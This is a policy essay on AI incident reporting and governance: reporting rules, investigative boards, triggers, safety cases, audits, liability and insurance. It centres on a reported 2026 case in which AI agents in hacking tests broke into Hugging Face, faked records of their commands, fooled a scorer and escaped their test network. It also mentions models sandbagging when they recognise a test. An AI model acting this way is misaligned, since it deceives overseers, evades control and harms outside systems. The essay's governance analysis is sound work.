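After an incident, a developer should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether they were involved. It should keep the model's weights, its logs and a record of any actions its safeguards blocked. According to National Law Review, people should verify the main facts, and AI models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach had no such check on its AI readers.

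Before restarting, the developer should confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. If the incident happened during training, the developer should also avoid a fix that teaches the model to hide the behaviour better.

Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents used, including those who were not the final target, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. In July, this would have covered Modal and the four other services where agents had entered customer accounts. After making any legally required reports, developers can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agents did without permission and why.

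The agencies have described the scope inconsistently. A press release from the NSA (2026) says that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts". A company relying on that summary might not report an incident in which agents took over one of its own servers, although the guidance covers it.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so under California's law only the deception clause could have applied. Some agents had faked records of their commands. That clause's exclusion for tests would probably not have helped OpenAI, since ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception.

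But their target was the automatic scorer, not a person. Lawyers could dispute whether fooling a scorer gets around a developer's "controls or monitoring" and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company would have reported the breach, but these doubts would have given a secretive one credible grounds for not reporting it.

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Due date |
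|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Doubtful | 4 August, if it applied |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force; doubtful even if it had been | 23 July, if it had been in force and applied |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, unless the damage counted as serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| US federal guidance | No, because it is voluntary and came out in October | None |

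OpenAI could have disputed even the code's deadline, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The research model that caused most of the damage had also never been on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol had.

None of these deadlines would have mattered much, since OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. A report on the earlier takeover of OpenAI's package server could have been more useful. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, so a 72-hour rule that covered it would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator could then have asked why OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests the day before. Only the federal guidance clearly covers an event like the takeover, but it is voluntary.

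Another weakness of short deadlines is that they start only when the company learns of the incident. A 72-hour rule would have had no effect during the 72 days before Anthropic detected the false police tip. A company that never searches its logs can legally stay silent about incidents it would have had to report if it had found them. New York's law reduces this problem slightly because the deadline can start once the company knows enough to believe an incident occurred, even if it hasn't formally decided that one did. But the law does not require the company to search.

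### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful report explains what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

If, in a hypothetical case, a candid report raised a company's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, reporting would cost the company an expected $5 million. New York's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that cared only about these sums would stay silent even if it were certain to pay the first fine. Getting caught could also damage its reputation and its defence in court, so the real incentive to report is stronger than these sums imply, but the fine adds little to that incentive.

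The federal guidance does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court. National Law Review therefore advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for a company, but it could prevent outsiders from ever seeing the most candid account of what went wrong.

California and New York keep reports confidential, which protects trade secrets and prevents attackers from learning about weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed. But other developers learn only what appears in the yearly summary, and victims may learn nothing. The protection for companies is also limited, because a court can still order a company to hand over its own copy of a report that is exempt from public records laws.

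New York's office must also consider sending reports to the state attorney general, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. The attorney general is the official who can sue developers under the Act. Pilots trust NASA largely because it does not pass their names to the FAA, but AI developers in New York would have no similar assurance.

Lawmakers could instead offer limited immunity. A 2015 US law already protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyberattacks with the government. Congress keeps renewing the law for short periods, once until January 2026 and then until September (Byte Back, 2026). The latest extension expires in December, and 35 industry groups have asked Congress for another, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law mainly covers technical data,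 such as the address an attack came from, so it would probably not cover a developer's account of why its own agents exceeded their limits.

Immunity is harder to justify for an AI company than for a pilot. A pilot is on board the aircraft and earns nothing extra by taking a risk, whereas an AI company can profit from a risky test that mostly endangers other people. If the company could avoid all liability by filing a report within ten days, it would have less reason to prevent incidents.

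A narrower protection seems better, under which courts could refuse to admit the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue using logs, emails and testimony. It could apply only to near misses that the company did not cause deliberately, and not to events that harmed someone outside the company. Even then, a victim of a later accident might be unable to use a report showing that the company had known about the fault for months.

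A separate scheme could protect engineers, who resemble pilots more than their employers do. The OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board before the breach might have reached someone with more reason to worry if they had been able to report it confidentially outside the company.

### Proposals for an independent investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argued in September that Congress should create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. They noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit it to that incident and keep some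 information confidential.

Such a body could have investigated the events in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, which METR's inquiry excluded. Unlike METR, it would not have needed an invitation. But it would need people who understand frontier AI systems, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. The NTSB has a similar problem, since it relies on manufacturers for technical knowledge.

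On 18 November, the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced a weaker version of the idea in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, Infosecurity Magazine reports. An earlier bill from Senator Ed Markey would also cover oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

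Like the NTSB, the board would keep blame out of its reviews, but it would sit inside CISA, whereas the NTSB is independent. CISA helped write the October guidance, so a board investigating a breakout might have to decide whether its own agency's advice was good enough. A majority of members would also have to vote for each investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would at least make it easier to notice when it avoided an embarrassing one. Arnold and Llerena's fixed triggers would give the board less discretion to avoid such cases.

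The US had a similar board until recently, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it still published a severe report on Microsoft's security. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. Establishing the new board by an act of Congress would make it harder to abolish, but would not guarantee that its members could finish an unwelcome investigation.

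The ROOT CAUSE Act also covers only cyber incidents. It could apply when a model hacks into a company, but probably not when a model sends police a false murder tip.

### What reporting cannot find

Records of near misses help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that existing data showed 15,214 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years, including 85 in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have seen the danger from these data without any more reports from pilots.

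Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may falsify the record of its own actions. Some of the July agents had developed a tool to fake their own commands. The federal guidance therefore recommends keeping logs that agents cannot access. TechRadar adds that organisations affected by an agent's actions should keep their own logs and check the agent's account of what it did.

Reporting and investigation can't help with dangers that leave no trace, such as an AI that behaves well while it waits for a chance to do harm, or an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer. A slow loss of human influence may never produce an incident to report.

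## Policies that do not depend on a warning

Some dangers may give no warning until it is too late, so governments also have to decide whether to act without waiting for one. We can write that choice as a calculation.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that AI development is heading for a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units. Taking a precaution now would remove the danger but cause a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the danger was real.

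Waiting costs nothing at first. If the danger is real, a warning may come in time and people may heed it, in which case they pay 1 for the precaution. Otherwise they lose 100. If there is no danger, a false alarm still leads them to pay for the precaution 10% of the time. Let w be the chance of a timely, heeded warning when the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is then:

0.05 × [w × 1 + (1 − w) × 100] + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 5.095 − 4.95w

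This is less than 1 only if w is greater than 4.095/4.95, or about 83%.

Reaching 83% is hard, because a warning has to occur, come early enough and lead to action that works. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before, w would be 51% and the loss from waiting would be about 2.6. For w to reach 83%, each would need a chance of about 94%. The response to the incidents of 2026 gives little reason to be that confident that people will act.

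| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if w is above |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| The danger is 1% likely | 10% |
| The danger is 50% likely | 99% |
| The catastrophe costs 1,000 | 98% |
| The precaution costs 3 | 47% |
| The precaution costs 5 | 10% |
| False alarms occur in half of safe worlds | 90% |
| A rule made now works half the time, and a later one always works | 32% |
| The same, but people can replace a failed early rule after a warning | 61% |

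The starting probability matters most. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. At that probability, waiting makes sense only if a warning is almost certain to come and be heeded. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, their expected loss is 0.12, so they should not accept a loss of 1 to prevent it, even if they were sure that no warning would come. They might accept it if they thought the catastrophe would be a loss of far more than 100.

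### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that people don't yet know which precaution would work, although the basic example assumes they do. Suppose a rule written today would work in only half of the dangerous worlds, while a rule written after a warning would always work because people would have seen what went wrong. The expected loss from acting now is then 3.5, with 1 from the rule and 2.5 from the remaining danger. Waiting has a lower expected loss if the chance of a warning that people heed is above 32%, which is plausible.

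Rules can go out of date quickly. Lawfare gives the example of a law that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed size, which could soon miss smaller, newly designed models with equally dangerous abilities. Bad rules can also last a long time. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and did not free light vehicles from these limits until 1896. Before the July breach, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case for patience. He thought much stronger action might well become necessary, but first wanted clearer evidence of imminent danger, with enough detail to write sensible rules.

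This argument is much weaker if people can correct an early rule. If they can replace a failed rule after a warning, at a further cost of 1, waiting costs less only when the chance of a heeded warning is above 61%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that officials be able to revise thresholds and replace the measures they use. It also points out that early choices about a technology shape what is possible later. This is another reason not to wait, because companies keep making such choices in the meantime.

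Early measures should be easy to correct and, if possible, produce evidence, as a duty to test models would. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to correct and would produce no evidence.

### Triggers agreed in advance

After the stock market crash of 1987, US exchanges adopted automatic trading halts. Today, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is serious. These halts took effect four times in March 2020.

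An AI company can make the same kind of commitment, called a pre-agreed trigger. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Tests of those abilities would have provided the evidence, so the promise did not depend on near misses.

The pledge to pause did depend on Anthropic keeping it. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause pledge would matter most in a close race, because companies are then most tempted to take risks. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company. That may be true, but it supports a trigger that binds every developer at once, as the exchanges' rule binds every trader.

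Anthropic has paused without the pledge. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by the end of November the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. But nobody outside the company could have counted on this beforehand.

A trigger can also use small incidents, whether or not anybody finds them frightening. For example, a regulator could require a developer to stop a class of tests whenever an agent sends traffic outside the test network, and to restart them only after an outside evaluator approves the repair. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop some of its tests in late May 2026, when staff noticed that agents had reached the internet. The rule would fail if nobody noticed the traffic. A trigger based on abilities fails in a similar way if the model recognises the test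 and does badly on purpose.

### Demonstrations and evaluations

In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory tested whether a cyberattack could physically destroy power grid equipment. They sent commands that repeatedly connected a large diesel generator to the grid out of sync, and within minutes it was smoking and wrecked. The government learned of the danger without anyone losing electricity, but many utilities were still slow to install protective equipment.

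AI researchers can use the same approach by giving a model the chance to misbehave where it can do no harm. They can do this as soon as they have a model to test, without waiting for an incident. They can also design the experiment so that the result is much more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, which is seldom true of an accident. In the best designs, researchers state beforehand what would count as a bad result. They also include a version without any prompt that encourages the behaviour, to answer the usual objection that the experimenters induced it.

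Testing can make waiting more reasonable. Suppose incidents alone would give a 50% chance of a heeded warning, and tests would lead to action in 70% of the cases that incidents missed. The total chance is then 85%, just above the 83% threshold in the basic example. But if tests also cause false alarms in a tenth of the safe worlds that would otherwise have none, the threshold rises to about 84%, and waiting is only barely worth it.

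The most obvious weakness is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. The test itself can also be dangerous, since the Hugging Face breach began as an evaluation. People may also dismiss a laboratory result more easily than an accident, as the slow response to the wrecked generator suggests.

### Safety cases before training

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe. A regulator has to accept the safety case. Although a disaster prompted this requirement, operators must meet it whether or not another one occurs.

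A similar law for AI could apply once a developer plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would have to argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it if it tried, or that there was good reason to trust it. The first claim would be hardest to support before training, because developers could only predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models.

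Making the case before training also deals with a gap in rules that apply only when a company sells a product. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

Near misses are useful here because they can disprove a claim in a safety case. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would presumably have stated that agents could not reach the internet or each other. When staff found that agents could do both, the safety case would have failed, and OpenAI would have needed a new one before continuing.

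But a safety case can become a paper exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the fault because they had assumed from the start that a plane that had flown for decades was safe. An AI regulator would need staff who could reject a well-written but mistaken argument.

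### Audits and evaluators inside companies

Auditors check a company's claims at intervals, and embedded evaluators work inside the company continuously. Neither has to wait for an incident. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have read the agents' message board in May, when the company's leaders did not know about it. Evaluators can also look for problems that would never lead to a report, such as a model that behaves differently when there is no sign of monitoring.

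US states have considered making audits compulsory. *The California Report* noted in June 2025 that bills in Illinois and New York would require AI developers to undergo annual third-party audits, and Illinois has pursued the idea in SB 315. A legal requirement can cover developers that never signed the White House accord, but its value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These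 auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder, because no instrument measures whether an AI model is safe, and few people are qualified to do the job. But under the White House accord the companies can largely choose their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

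### Plans for a crisis

An emergency law can be drafted before a near miss, but it probably won't pass without one. The draft should specify who can order a company to stop, on what evidence and for how long, and the law should expire unless legislators renew it. It should also cover incidents that begin in tests, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover.

Officials can prepare an emergency plan without waiting for a new law. In July 2026 Hugging Face could not identify whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI learned of its connection to the attack almost by chance. A list of emergency contacts at every developer would have cost very little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes learning the right lessons in emergency planning, as well as limiting the immediate harm.

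A plan can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain's main pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. An AI plan written in 2027 might deal only with escaped AI agents and be of little use against a biological attack.

### The means to slow down

Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development if leaders decide to. They think a halt will eventually be necessary, but argue that even people who disagree should want the option.

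The most practical method is to regulate computer chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips and very few companies can make them. Governments could record where the chips go, inspect large data centres and restrict what their owners do with them. They would also need to agree with each other on what to inspect and what would justify a halt. The US and China have so far agreed only on a channel for discussing incidents.

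A government could build all this without any near miss, but would probably need one to use it. The technical part could also become less effective if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, because inspectors would then have to find much smaller data centres. Barnett and Scher list other drawbacks, including slower benefits from AI and some risk that the world gets stuck with a bad authority. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high under light regulation, but these ratings are their own judgements.

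Christiano, by contrast, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters most. Slowing down first makes more sense if building the off switch would take longer than building a dangerous AI. If governments have several years, they could build the off switch before any slowdown and give up less.

### Damages for what could have happened

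Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it does not work for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it paid the victims' families.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe occurs. He would let juries award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

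Suppose that training and using a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in harm that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $10 million. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a small incident with the same cause, after which victims could sue. To make the developer expect to pay $10 million, a court would have to charge it $10 billion ($10 million ÷ 1/1,000) after each such incident.

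In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking a risky drug, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million.

This leaves out a step. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong like this, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million for creating $2 billion of risk. The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* corrects for this:

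S = N × (Cp/Ct) × (Ep/Ea)

- S is the punitive award to one victim.
- N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate.
- Cp is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- Ct is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- Ep measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk.
- Ea is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

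Because Ct is an expected value, a less likely incident leads to a larger award. But Weil suggests estimating Ct from the harm the system has actually done, which would bring back the shortfall.

Ep and Ea are meant to stop a company from eliminating small incidents while leaving the large danger in place. If precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, Ep is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, Ep is 0.2 and the award is smaller. Nobody yet knows how to measure these quantities well. In the example, if an expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

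The law is another obstacle. Victims normally have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts do not treat declining to build the system as a precaution it should have taken. Weil would apply strict liability instead. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks courts are unlikely to make these changes and that legislators would have to.

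*How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a more conventional approach, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI developers. Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that product liability generally requires a commercial sale, so it would be a poor fit for the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

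### When small incidents are rare

If legislators set the rules beforehand, Weil's scheme could work without an incident. Developers only need to expect that a small incident is likely enough and that they would have to pay for it.

Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if warning shots are unlikely. The table continues the example with the $10 million expected harm, on the assumption that the developer can pay at most $100 billion.

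| Chance of a small incident | Award needed | What the developer can expect to pay | Share of the risk it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $1 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 trillion | $100,000 | 1% |

Once the award exceeds what the company can pay, the incentive is proportional to the chance of a small incident. An AI that hides its aims until it can succeed would cause few small incidents, so liability would do least to prevent the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. The scheme is better suited to reckless agents like those of July 2026.

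Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal under which frontier developers would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying more. If they could raise $1 trillion between them, they could pay the full damages in the example, even for incidents as rare as one in 100,000. Each company would also have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. However, no such arrangement would help after a disaster that left nobody alive to sue.

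### What insurance could add

Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. An insurer would charge for the risk before anything went wrong, and a developer that could not find affordable cover could not train or release the model. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, says this requirement would restrain developers who underrate the danger or expect few warning shots.

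That works only if the insurer expects more incidents than the developer does. With cover of $10 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full claim justifies a premium of about $10 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. If the chance of a small incident is one in a million, the fair premium is only $10,000. The insurer has no reason to charge for a catastrophe far beyond the policy's limit.

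Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions more than offset this effect. He wants a narrow requirement that AI developers insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that they would own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

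Insurers are far from offering such cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, one two-hundredth of the award in the example. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

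Even a small insurance policy can be useful, since insurers often test a model before they agree to cover it. But insurance designed to speed up the use of AI, which is what Allen (2026) wants in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, might not restrain frontier developers much.

The government could charge developers directly for the remaining risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls Weil's punitive damages a noisy signal and doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably indicate larger dangers. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to risk. In the example, the developer would pay $10 million at the start, no matter how rare small incidents were. Someone would still have to estimate the one-in-a-million chance, probably with less evidence than a jury would have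 after an incident.

Since 1957 US law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance but capped what they owe after an accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI and argues that a cap makes little difference, because a bankrupt company can't pay more anyway. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as possible.

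Some opponents of regulation now present liability as a substitute for it. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability for AI companies but rejects it as a replacement for regulation. The table of rare incidents gives a good reason to agree with him, because liability is weakest when there would be no recovery from the first serious accident.

### A clear warning, an ambiguous one, or none

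| Tool | Clear warning | Ambiguous warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed triggers | Work if they cover the event | Work well, since nobody has to agree on what the event means | Work only if tied to abilities |
| Demonstrations and evaluations | Help to find the cause | Can test rival explanations | Can supply the missing evidence |
| Safety cases | Developer must revise them | Developer must answer the new evidence | Still apply |
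| Audits and embedded evaluators | Check the repair | Can read the full record | Can look for hidden faults |
| Draft laws and emergency plans | Most useful | Laws may lack support; plans still help | Ready but unused |
| Means to slow development | Leaders may use them | Leaders may disagree | Unused unless forecasts or tests persuade leaders |
| Punitive damages | Work if victims can sue | Depend on the jury's view of the risk | Work only if developers expected incidents |

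After a clear warning, speed matters most. A government could use an already drafted law, an emergency plan and a way to slow development within days or weeks. Auditors could check that the law addressed the actual cause.

Ambiguous warnings are harder to handle, and so far most AI incidents have been ambiguous. A trigger should stop the activity while people argue about what happened. Embedded evaluators can then examine the records, and researchers can repeat the event under controlled conditions. Requiring the company to defend a new safety case before restarting would also put the burden of proof on the company, which has the most information.

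If there is no warning, only measures triggered by a developer's plans or a system's abilities will apply. Safety cases before training, independently assigned auditors and regular tests for dangerous abilities qualify, as would a government charge based on risk. These measures also work in the other two cases, so they should come first. Legislators should add a power to halt development, which they could draft before they need it.

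A long period without a warning would not necessarily justify dropping these measures. The analyst who started at 5% lowered their estimate to about 2.3% after such a period. If a catastrophe costs 100, the expected loss is still 2.3, more than twice the cost of the precaution.
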